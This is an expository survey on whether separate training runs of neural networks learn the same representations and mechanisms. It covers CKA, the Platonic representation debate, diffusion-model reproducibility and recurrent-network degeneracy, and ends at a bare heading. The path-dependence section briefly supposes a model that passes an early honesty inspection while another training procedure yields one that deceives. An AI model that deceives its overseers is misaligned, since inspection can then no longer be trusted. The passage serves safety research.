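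$$Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 36 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{12^2 + 4^2}{\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2}\,\sqrt{36^2 + 4^2}} = \frac{160}{204.9} \approx 0.78$$

Other versions of run B show how the three methods differ. In the last row, the pattern $c = (1, -1, -1, 1)$ is uncorrelated with $a$ and $b$.

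| Run B's units | Average one-to-one correlation | Average canonical correlation | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped: $b$ and $a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated: $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched: $3a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| One unit replaced: $a$ and $c$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Matching units one-to-one can miss information that both runs learned but divide differently among their units. But even a perfect CCA or CKA score doesn't mean that any single unit in one run has a counterpart in the other, which matters for interpreting units one at a time.

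CKA can also be high when two runs differ in a weak feature. If run A has units $3a$ and $b$ while run B has $3a$ and $c$, their CKA is 0.99, even though their second units have nothing in common. When Kornblith and colleagues compared two trained networks, the final hidden layers shared only about ten dimensions, one for each class in CIFAR-10.

They defend this emphasis on strong directions by arguing that gradient descent is also sensitive to scale and that the strongest directions tend to recur between runs. They also tested whether each measure could find the corresponding layer in another run of the same ten-layer convolutional network. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while the two plain versions of CCA found it 1.4% and 10.6% of the time. On transformers, where all layers have the same width, every measure did reasonably well.

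### Why raw scores mislead

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The main evidence was that similarity scores between the representations of vision and language models rose with the models' ability.

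*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores such as CKA can rise without any real convergence. Width can raise them because CKA for two unrelated layers of $d$ independent units tested on $n$ inputs is roughly $d/n$ when $d$ is much smaller than $n$, so 100 units and 1,000 inputs give about 0.1 by chance. Depth can raise them because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. That maximum tends to rise with the number of comparisons, which grows from 4 for a pair of two-layer models to 16,384 for a pair of 128-layer models.

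The team's correction compares each score with what chance would produce:

1. Calculate the score for matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the photographs, and calculate the score again. If the reported score is the highest over all layers, find the highest again for each shuffle.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
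4. Set scores below the threshold to zero and rescale the rest, so that a perfect match still scores 1:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, and the team found no systematic rise in calibrated CKA with model size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, stayed near 0.85. They conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement. They add that a lack of calibrated evidence for global convergence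 doesn't disprove it.

### Structure or distance?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) replied that this comparison mixes up two differences. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. It builds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and scores two models by the share of links their trees have in common.

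Across the same 204 pairs, tree overlap also rose with model ability after calibration. Local and global agreement fell almost in parallel when shared links earned less credit if their lengths differed. At a moderately strict setting, 39% of the local score and 35% of the global score remained, and the rise with ability weakened as the requirement tightened. This suggests that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

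A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) challenged both conclusions in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and in their tests these made up about 88% of the links two trees shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly another measure of shared nearest neighbours, and is weak evidence of global agreement.

They also found that calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself remove a trend, because the threshold depends on whichever layers match best by chance. For the three LLaMA-1 models in their test, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction in all four model families. In one family, however, normalising the activity differently reversed the trends of both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap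 at the middle layer. It is still unclear whether models converge globally, and even the local trend is less secure than the calibrated results suggest.

Repeated runs of one model can agree much more closely than different models do. Shi and colleagues increased the number of test images from 256 to 16,384, which makes it much harder for two models' ten nearest neighbours to match. The typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 9.1% to 0.85%, but the overlap between Pythia-410M language models that differed only in seed hardly changed.

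Agreement on distances also depends on training. If a network's last step is a weighted sum, stretching its representation and shrinking the final weights to compensate leaves every output unchanged. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any finite training set size met the study's standard for agreement on distances. With a penalty on large weights, pairs reliably met it with 4,096 or more training examples.

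### When do two runs have the same mechanism?

Similarity scores compare networks' activity but not the steps that produce it. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on training dynamics, notes that when researchers find a circuit in one language model, they usually don't know whether it also exists in the same model trained from another seed.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five senses in which two models might have the same circuit: the circuits may do the same job, sit at the same depth, appear at the same point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar weights. Trott then searched nine seeds of each of four Pythia models for attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their position in the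 network varied more.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied how Pythia models tell apart the meanings of a word like "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the main release of the smallest model, two attention heads in the third layer stood out, and disabling the heads that Rivière and Trott had identified made the model worse at the task. According to *Position*, the layer of the most important heads varied between seeds. A finding that the model has heads for this task might therefore hold for another run even if those heads are in a different layer.

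An effect can appear in every training run but vary in size. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which language models do worse than chance on a task with a repeated name. The dip appeared in all nine runs tested, which differed in seed, data order or initial weights. Replacing the second occurrence of the name reduced the models' preference for the wrong answer in every run. But accuracy at the lowest point was 15% in one run and 36% in another.

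### Path dependence

AI alignment researchers use the term "path dependence" for how much a model's behaviour depends on the details of its training. The essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes two extremes. With high path dependence, the circuits that a network learns early vary between runs, persist through training and affect how the final model handles unfamiliar inputs. With low path dependence, later circuits replace the early ones, and every run produces much the same model.

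Path dependence affects what researchers can conclude from a safety check. Suppose they inspect a half-trained model and find that it answers questions honestly. If path dependence is high, the finding probably still holds for the finished model, but another laboratory using a slightly different procedure could get a model that deceives. If path dependence is low, the finished models should resemble each other, but changes late in training could make the early inspection worthless. The essay leaves open whether consistency over time and consistency between runs trade off in this way.

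Kwok and colleagues' experiments show that early changes can send a network to a different region of weight space, but a barrier between two networks doesn't establish that they behave differently. As counterevidence, one reader of the essay pointed out that induction heads, which help a language model continue repeated sequences, form at around the same point in training across many model sizes. Another argued that path dependence probably differs between training processes, in which case designers could influence it.

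## Can an architecture make separate runs produce the same model?

Some of the strongest evidence on this question comes from image diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In one experiment, two networks with no training images in common turned the same noise into nearly the same new face. Researchers disagree about how much of this agreement comes from the architecture and how much from the images.

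### How a diffusion model makes an image

To train a diffusion model, one takes an image $x$, adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel to get $y$, and trains a network, the denoiser, to recover $x$ from $y$ with the smallest average squared error. Training covers many noise levels. The best answer at each level is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $y$, weighted by their probability, or $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$. It has a simple relation to the probability density $p_\sigma(y)$ of noisy images:

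$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - y}{\sigma^2}$$

The left side is the score function, which gives the direction in which a small change to $y$ most increases its probability. A good denoiser therefore provides the score. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step along the score while lowering the noise level.

A deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise at each step, so the network and the starting noise fully determine the picture. Two networks with the same score function therefore produce the same picture from the same starting noise. Researchers can compare training runs by giving each network the same starting noise and comparing the resulting pictures.

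### Why a perfect learner only copies

For a finite training set $x_1, \dots, x_N$, there is an exact formula for the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss. It is a weighted average of the training images:

$$f^*(y) = \sum_{i=1}^N w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y - x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose there are two training images of one pixel each, with values 0 and 10, and the noisy pixel is 6. With $\sigma = 10$, the noise is so strong that either image could have produced the 6, and the formula gives 5.2. With $\sigma = 3$ it gives 7.5, and with $\sigma = 1$ it gives 9.9995. As the noise level falls, the nearest training image gets nearly all the weight. Each step moves the picture closer to that training image, which increases the image's weight, so the process ends with a copy of it.

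Networks that reached the minimum of their training loss would therefore agree completely if they had the same training set, but only because they copied its images, and would produce different images if their training sets differed. Any network that generates new images must have missed that minimum, so if two such networks agree, something else must explain it.

### Two networks with no training images in common

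In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping sets of one to 100,000 face photographs, scaled down to 80×80 pixels. The denoisers were U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it again.

When trained on up to 100 faces, each network reproduced images from its own training set, so the two networks disagreed. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces from the same noise, and these faces no longer resembled any in either training set. Their error on new images had also fallen to match their error on training images.

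In bias-variance terms, the variance due to the choice of training set had almost vanished. Kadkhodaie and colleagues treat this as a measure of the strength of the networks' inductive bias. Without a prior, the number of examples needed to estimate a probability density grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even if each of the 6,400 pixels could only be black or white, there would be $2^{6400}$ possible images, and a learner without a prior could infer almost nothing about the rest from 100,000 examples. Since the networks agree after so few examples, their inductive bias must restrict them to a narrow range of score functions.

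Variance would eventually fall for most learners given enough data, so how early it falls indicates the strength of the prior. Low variance also doesn't mean that the networks are right, since a denoiser that returned the same grey square for every input would have no variance. The team takes the realism of the generated faces as a sign that the bias is low too, but notes that realism doesn't guarantee this.

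To test whether the prior suits the data, the team used artificial images for which theory gives the best denoiser, or at least the fastest rate at which error can fall as noise decreases. Near any given input, a trained denoiser approximately splits the noisy image into patterns, shrinks each one by some factor, and adds them up again. For faces, the patterns were ripples that ran along contours and filled smooth regions. The team calls these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. Similar patterns are close to optimal for images made of smooth regions with smooth borders, and on such images the networks' error fell with the noise level at nearly the best possible rate.

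This prior suits pictures of a single disc less well. The pictures varied in only five ways: the disc's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. At low noise, an ideal denoiser keeps five patterns, one for each kind of variation, and removes everything else. The trained network kept those five plus ripples along the disc's edge and in the background, so it let some noise through. The number of extra patterns grew as the noise level fell.

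The team also applied the same shuffle to the pixels of every face, and the U-Net did substantially worse. Shuffling wouldn't affect a fully connected network, so the drop must come from the U-Net's bias toward relations between neighbouring pixels.

### Agreement across architectures and training methods

Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared pairs of networks with the same design. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared seven different diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. The models included U-Nets and a transformer, and also differed in how they added noise, which loss they used, and how they generated images. Each model generated images from the same 10,000 starting noises, and a copy-detection network scored how similar two models' images from the same noise were. Even for the two models that agreed least,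 the score was above 0.6 for 70% of the noises.

Agreement was also high for very small training sets, where all the models copied the same images. It was lower for intermediate sizes, then rose again as the models began to generate new images. The team thinks the models all learn the true distribution of images when they have enough data. To test this, they generated a training set with one model and trained a second model on it. The two models' images passed the similarity threshold 80% of the time.

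Two older kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, showed little of this agreement. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) explain in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* that these generators turn random vectors into images, and each run can pair vectors with images differently. This is possible because rotating all the vectors and adjusting the generator to match leaves the distribution of images unchanged. A diffusion model doesn't have this freedom, because the distribution of the data completely determines the score function. Some of the agreement between diffusion models therefore comes from what they learn to predict, regardless of their architecture.

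### Building images from training patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the new images to the two assumptions of a convolutional network, locality and equivariance to shifts. They derive the best denoiser that satisfies these assumptions by changing the perfect learner's weighted average:

1. **Equivariance alone.** Add every shifted copy of every training image to the average. The result can generate only shifted training images.
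2. **Locality alone.** Calculate each output pixel separately, and compare only the window around it with the same window in each training image. Different parts of a picture can now come from different training images, but each patch stays in its original place.
3. **Both together.** Compare the window around each pixel with every patch of that size, from every position in every training image.

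Let $\Omega_q$ be the window around pixel $q$, and let $p$ range over all the training patches. The denoised value of the pixel is then

$$f(y)_q = \frac{\sum_p p_{\text{centre}}\, \exp\!\left(-\|y_{\Omega_q} - p\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_p \exp\!\left(-\|y_{\Omega_q} - p\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}$$

This formula needs no training. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel of the final picture equals the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles the window around that pixel, so the picture is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

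For example, if the training set is one all-black and one all-white image and the windows are 3×3, a perfect learner can generate only those two images. The local formula can generate any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its window. Stripes two pixels wide qualify because each pixel's window contains six pixels of its own colour and three of the other, but stripes one pixel wide don't because those numbers are reversed. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

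For a given training set and window size, the formula has a single solution. If locality and equivariance determine what a network learns, every run that trains well should produce the same images, whatever its seed.

To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli compared its images with the images that trained convolutional networks produced from the same noise. They chose the window size at each noise level to match the networks, and found that it shrank as the noise was removed. They also accounted for the border of zeros that many networks add around an image, which lets a network detect where the edges are. On four sets of small images, the best version of the theory had a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Results for individual networks ranged from 0.89 to 0.96.

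The formula also predicted some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so each leg forms without information about how many others there are.

For a U-Net with self-attention, which can relate distant parts of a picture, the median $r^2$ on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for the perfect learner. The network often produced a recognisable object where the formula gave only a mosaic with a similar layout.

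### Does locality come from the network or from the images?

The theory takes its window sizes from trained networks and doesn't explain them. The architecture can't fully explain them either, since a U-Net's layers together cover the whole image. On faces, the output of Kamb and Ganguli's U-Net was closer to the position-specific formula than to the equivariant one. Eyes and mouths appear in about the same place in every picture, and the network could use the edges of the image to locate each pixel.

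Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the windows come from correlations between pixels. Their starting point is the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that only takes weighted sums of pixels. If $U$ holds the principal components of the training images (the uncorrelated patterns in which they vary) and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of each, the weights are

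$$W = U\, \text{diag}\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \sigma^2}\right) U^\top$$

Two neighbouring pixels, measured relative to their averages, might each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Their sum then varies a lot between images ($\lambda = 1.8$) and their difference varies little ($\lambda = 0.2$). At $\sigma^2 = 1$, the filter estimates each pixel as 0.40 times its own noisy value plus 0.24 times its neighbour's. At $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the weights are 0.97 and 0.02. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero at every noise level. The filter is therefore local when only nearby pixels are correlated, and its window shrinks as the noise falls, even though its design doesn't use distance.

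The team measured how strongly each output pixel of a trained network depended on each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar patterns, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. In a U-Net trained on centred faces, the pattern varied by pixel and followed the correlations between facial features, such as the two eyes.

In the most direct test, the team added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 training image, in a random colour for each image, and trained a new U-Net. At low noise levels, the network's pattern of dependence took the shape of the W, so a convolutional network can learn a relation between distant pixels when the data contain one. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization in Diffusion Transformers* finds that diffusion transformers that generalise well tend to learn local attention in their early layers, although their architecture does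 not require it.

Lukoianov and colleagues then replaced Kamb and Ganguli's square windows with windows derived from the Wiener filter, and dropped equivariance, which hadn't improved the results. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) later described the new formula as one case of a wider family of analytical models. The table shows the average $r^2$ between several formulas' predictions and the pictures generated by a trained U-Net without attention. The formula from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also combines local denoisers, but takes the shape of its windows from a trained network.

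| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Local denoisers with measured windows | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same U-Net trained with another seed | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula does much worse here than in their own tests, which used different networks, so its fit evidently depends on the network. The last row matters more for repeatability, because it shows that two runs of the same U-Net agreed with each other much better than any formula agreed with either run, particularly on digits. The runs must share something that neither the patches nor the correlations explain.

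### The same thousand faces, five architectures

If image statistics alone determined the result, small changes to the architecture would make little difference. Levine and Weiss tested this in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (May 2026) by training five U-Net variants on the same 1,000 faces and starting them from the same noise. Among other things, they varied the number of pooling layers, which reduce the image's resolution and so widen the area that each output depends on.

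| U-Net | Generated images |
|---|---|
| Standard, three pooling layers | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted |
| Fewer channels | Blurred |
| Opposite edges joined, instead of a border of zeros | Facial features without regard to location |

Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when the architecture's inductive bias fits the distribution of the images. The data were identical, so their statistics can't explain the differences between the networks' results. Nor can locality explain all of them, because the standard network and the last two have the same maximum window size.

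They also prove that some simpler architectures limit what a model can generate. A linear denoiser always generates a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the data, so two data sets that share these give the same distribution. A network that passes each image through a layer of $h$ units can generate only images that lie on a surface of at most $h$ dimensions. In their experiments, fully connected networks with 1,000 units in this layer copied the 1,000 training faces, while those with 500 or 100 did not.

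Levine and Weiss acknowledge that a thousand faces is a small training set. At that size, Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks were between copying and generating new faces, so architecture may matter more than usual. Training time also complicates the result. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that large models avoid copying mainly because training stops before they start, since the time it takes to start copying grows in proportion to the size of the data set. In their experiments, larger networks also began copying sooner, so the U-Net with four pooling layers may have copied partly because it reached that stage faster. Levine and Weiss's experiment refutes the idea that data statistics are sufficient, but it doesn't show that the five variants would still differ after training on 100,000 faces.

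### What two halves of a data set have in common

Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan looked for the simplest explanation of why networks trained on non-overlapping sets of images generate similar images. They trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces. All four networks generated similar images from the same noise, and these images were closer to each other than to the nearest training images.

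A linear denoiser already produces much of this effect. It turns starting noise $x_T$, with standard deviation $\sigma_T$, into the image

$$x_0 = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}\left(\Sigma + \sigma_T^2 I\right)^{-1/2}(x_T - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training images. Two large random samples of faces have nearly the same mean and covariance, so their linear denoisers generate nearly the same images, and these look similar to the deep networks' images. When Wang and colleagues deliberately split the data so that the two sets differed in mean or variance, the deep networks agreed much less.

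The team used random matrix theory, which describes the average behaviour of large tables of random numbers, to calculate how much two linear denoisers should disagree after training on $n$ images each. Having too few images has the same average effect as extra noise, raising $\sigma^2$ to a larger value $\kappa$. Along a principal component with variance $\lambda$, the disagreement in a single denoising step is proportional to

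$$\frac{\lambda}{(\lambda + \kappa)^2}$$

With $\kappa = 1$, this is 0.25 for $\lambda = 1$ but about 0.01 for $\lambda = 100$ or $\lambda = 0.01$. Both denoisers keep patterns much stronger than the noise and discard much weaker ones, so they disagree most about patterns roughly as strong as the noise. For large $n$, the overall disagreement falls in proportion to $1/n$. In finished images, fine details need more data to become consistent than broad shapes do.

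The theory is worse at predicting how much deep networks disagree. For U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces, the rank correlation between predicted and actual disagreement across starting noises was only 0.33, and the actual disagreements were much larger than predicted. Shared means and covariances seem to be necessary for close agreement, but the non-linear part of what the networks learn still varies between training sets.

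### Pixels with a few possible values

When an architecture enforces locality strictly, one can calculate how much data it takes to fix what a network learns. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extend Kamb and Ganguli's theory to data in which each pixel has one of $K$ values. In uniform diffusion, each pixel keeps its value with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise gets a random one. The best local, equivariant denoiser again compares a noisy window with all the training patches, but gives each patch a weight of $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels that differ and

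$$\beta = \log\left(1 + \frac{\alpha K}{1 - \alpha}\right)$$

With two values, each mismatched pixel divides a patch's weight by 3 when $\alpha = 0.5$ and by 19 when $\alpha = 0.9$, where there is less noise.

A 3×3 window of black and white pixels has only $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns, so 5,000 images contain many examples of the common ones, and two separate sets of 5,000 images would lead to nearly the same formula. A 7×7 window of pixels with eight possible values has $8^{49}$ patterns, about $10^{44}$, so nearly every noisy window is new. Consistent with this, on CIFAR-10 images reduced to eight values, a trained convolutional network and the formula agreed less often on the most likely value as the window grew, from 92% of the time with 3×3 windows to 89% with 5×5 and 82% with 7×7. The match improved with more training images.

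The theory is incomplete for masked diffusion, which hides pixels instead of changing them. The best local denoiser uses only training patches that match every visible pixel exactly, so its output is undefined when none match. Trained networks still produce an output in that case. Bechara and colleagues could imitate it by also counting near matches and fitting $\beta$ to each network, but they describe this as a heuristic. They think the fitted value depends on the architecture and the training process.

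### How much of the agreement belongs to architecture?

A sufficiently strict architecture can make separate runs produce the same model. Linear denoisers trained on different sets of face images are nearly identical, but they capture only the mean and covariance of the data. Networks whose architecture restricts them to small windows of the image come close to a formula with one solution, but they can generate images with errors, such as trousers with three legs.

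For realistic images, the agreement doesn't seem to come from convolution. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, diffusion transformers trained on separate sets of images agreed with each other more closely than U-Nets did at every training set size, although U-Nets have a stronger built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. Diffusion training has a single target, and large samples of similar images have similar statistics, so any architecture that suits images and doesn't copy its training images can end up close to the same result. The scrambled faces and the five U-Nets show that these conditions matter, but several quite different designs meet them.

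Architecture matters more when the data don't determine the answer. Zhang and colleagues also used their CIFAR-10 models for inpainting, or filling in the missing part of a picture. U-Nets still agreed with other U-Nets, and transformers with other transformers, but agreement between the two types fell markedly. Zhang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The inpainting method uses the slope of the network's output as well as the output itself, and it gives the network inputs unlike those in its training data.

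## What else decides whether runs agree?

Diffusion training gives every run the same target. Many other tasks specify the right answer but leave open how a network reaches it. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, show this clearly. At each step $t$, the network updates an internal state $h_t$ from the previous state and the new input $x_t$:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

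Two networks can produce the same outputs while their states follow quite different paths. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a few types.

### Four tasks and 3,400 recurrent networks

To find out what increases or reduces this variation, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks, typically 50 for each condition. "Solution degeneracy" is their term for differences between networks that perform a task equally well. They used four tasks:

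- In the flip-flop task, each input channel occasionally carries a +1 or −1, and the network must keep reporting the latest one.
- In delayed discrimination, the network receives two pulses with a pause between them and reports which was larger.
- In sine wave generation, a constant input specifies a frequency, and the network produces a wave of that frequency.
- In path integration, the network receives a direction and speed at each step and keeps track of its position.

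The team stopped training each network soon after it reached a set error for its task, so the networks in each comparison were about equally good. The team then measured how much the networks varied at three levels.

To compare the networks' behaviour, the team doubled the length of the trial or the pause and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors. To compare their weights, the team reordered one network's units to match another's as closely as possible, then measured the distance between the two recurrent weight matrices.

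For dynamics, they fitted a matrix $A$ to each network that predicts how its recent activity will change in the next step. The distance between two networks is

$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_C \|A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1}\|_F$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection. Suppose one network's state circles the origin by a quarter turn per step. A second network whose state circles the other way is at distance 0, because a reflection lines the two up. A third whose state circles in the same way but also halves in size at each step is at distance 0.71, because no rotation or reflection can undo the shrinking. When the team compared two samples of activity from the same network, the distances were on average about a tenth of those between networks, so the differences between runs were real.

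| Factor increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Strength of feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Width | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty for sparse or low-rank weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The team made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the pause or requiring a second output. The networks' dynamics then became more alike, possibly because fewer dynamics can solve a harder task. Their weights became less alike, probably in part because harder tasks require larger changes from the random starting weights.

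Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal features, rather than using the random features it starts with. The team controlled its strength by dividing the network's output by a constant $\gamma$ and adjusting the learning rate to match. A larger $\gamma$ forces the weights to change more. Networks with strong feature learning had similar dynamics on the training task, but their errors on longer trials were larger and more varied. The team suspects overfitting. Two runs can therefore solve the training task similarly and still respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

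The result for width depends on holding feature learning constant. In ordinary training, widening a network tends to weaken feature learning, which can make the dynamics less alike. The result for weights may also be partly an artefact. When comparing networks of different sizes, the team divided the distance between weight matrices by the number of weights. For two unrelated $n \times n$ matrices with entries of a fixed typical size, the distance grows as $n$ while the number of weights grows as $n^2$, so wider networks would look closer together even if their weights were unrelated.

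### Penalties are soft priors

The penalties that made runs more alike are part of the loss, not the architecture:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i |w_i| \qquad \text{or} \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \sigma_i$$

The first penalises the size of each weight $w_i$ and drives many weights to zero. The second penalises the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the recurrent weight matrix, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. This favours low-rank matrices, which act along only a few directions. Both penalties are soft priors, so Huang and colleagues' results don't show whether an architecture that fixed the rank or removed connections in advance would have the same effect.

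The penalties also shrink the weights, and halving every weight in two networks halves the distance between them. The greater similarity in dynamics and behaviour is therefore better evidence than weight distance that the penalties bring runs together.

The effects on dynamics and weights also appeared when the team trained networks to predict a chaotic system. In a preliminary test with gated recurrent units, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, harder tasks again made dynamics more alike and weights less alike. But when the team used a version of canonical correlation analysis, which ignores the order of events, to compare activity, the four factors had no such consistent effect.

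### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Agreement between runs doesn't show that a task has only one solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to search for others by training networks one after another and penalising each new one if a linear formula can predict its activity from that of the earlier networks.

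The networks it found stored information in activity that kept changing, whereas ordinary networks often store it in activity that settles into a stable pattern. Some of the new networks also did better in difficult, unfamiliar conditions. The architecture and the task allowed these solutions, so agreement between ordinary runs must partly reflect which solutions the training process favors.

Runs can also share one part of a solution and differ in others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures for the same task and loss, but in most runs the units that produced one slow rhythm were fairly independent of the other units.

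### A shared method with different components

These recurrent networks are hard to describe completely, so it is difficult to tell whether two of them use the same algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) chose tasks where they could work out the algorithm. They trained small networks to combine two members of a mathematical group, for example by adding hours on a clock or combining two successive shuffles of five cards. The group of shuffles has 120 members, one for each possible shuffle.

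They found that the networks combined members $a$ and $b$ in three steps:

1. Convert $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, chosen so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, multiply the result by $\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the member that reverses $c$, and add up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when $c = ab$, because the two matrices then cancel out.

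On a 12-hour clock, the matrix for hour $k$ can be a rotation by $30k$ degrees. Adding 10 and 3 gives a rotation of 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The diagonal of a rotation by $\theta$ adds up to $2\cos\theta$. If $\theta$ is the angle between this rotation and the rotation for a possible answer, the answer 1 scores 2, the answer 2 scores 1.73 and the answer 7 scores −2.

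A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices. Mathematicians call these sets representations, but the term doesn't refer here to a network's internal activity. For card shuffles, the simplest non-trivial set assigns +1 to any shuffle that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Another uses 4×4 matrices. A network can use one set or add the scores from several.

Chughtai and colleagues found this method in fully connected networks and transformers trained on seven groups, with four seeds each. But when they trained a fully connected network on card shuffles with 50 seeds, the runs differed in which sets of matrices they learned and how many. Most often a run learned two sets, typically the ±1 set and one of the 4×4 sets. None learned the 6×6 set. Transformers consistently learned fewer sets than fully connected networks, despite having more weights.

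The team calls this weak universality, meaning that runs follow the same principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Under strong universality, all similarly trained models would have the same features and circuits. If universality is weak, studying one run can reveal the general method, but not which components another run uses.

Even the general method is in dispute. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the experiments on shuffles of five and six objects but explained the networks differently, through cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up a group, such as the odd and even hours on a clock. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) combined the two explanations and tested the result by using it to prove guarantees about each network's performance. This worked for a large fraction of the networks, but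 many of the others did not fit the explanation. Weak universality may therefore hold for most runs but not all.

### The clock and the pizza

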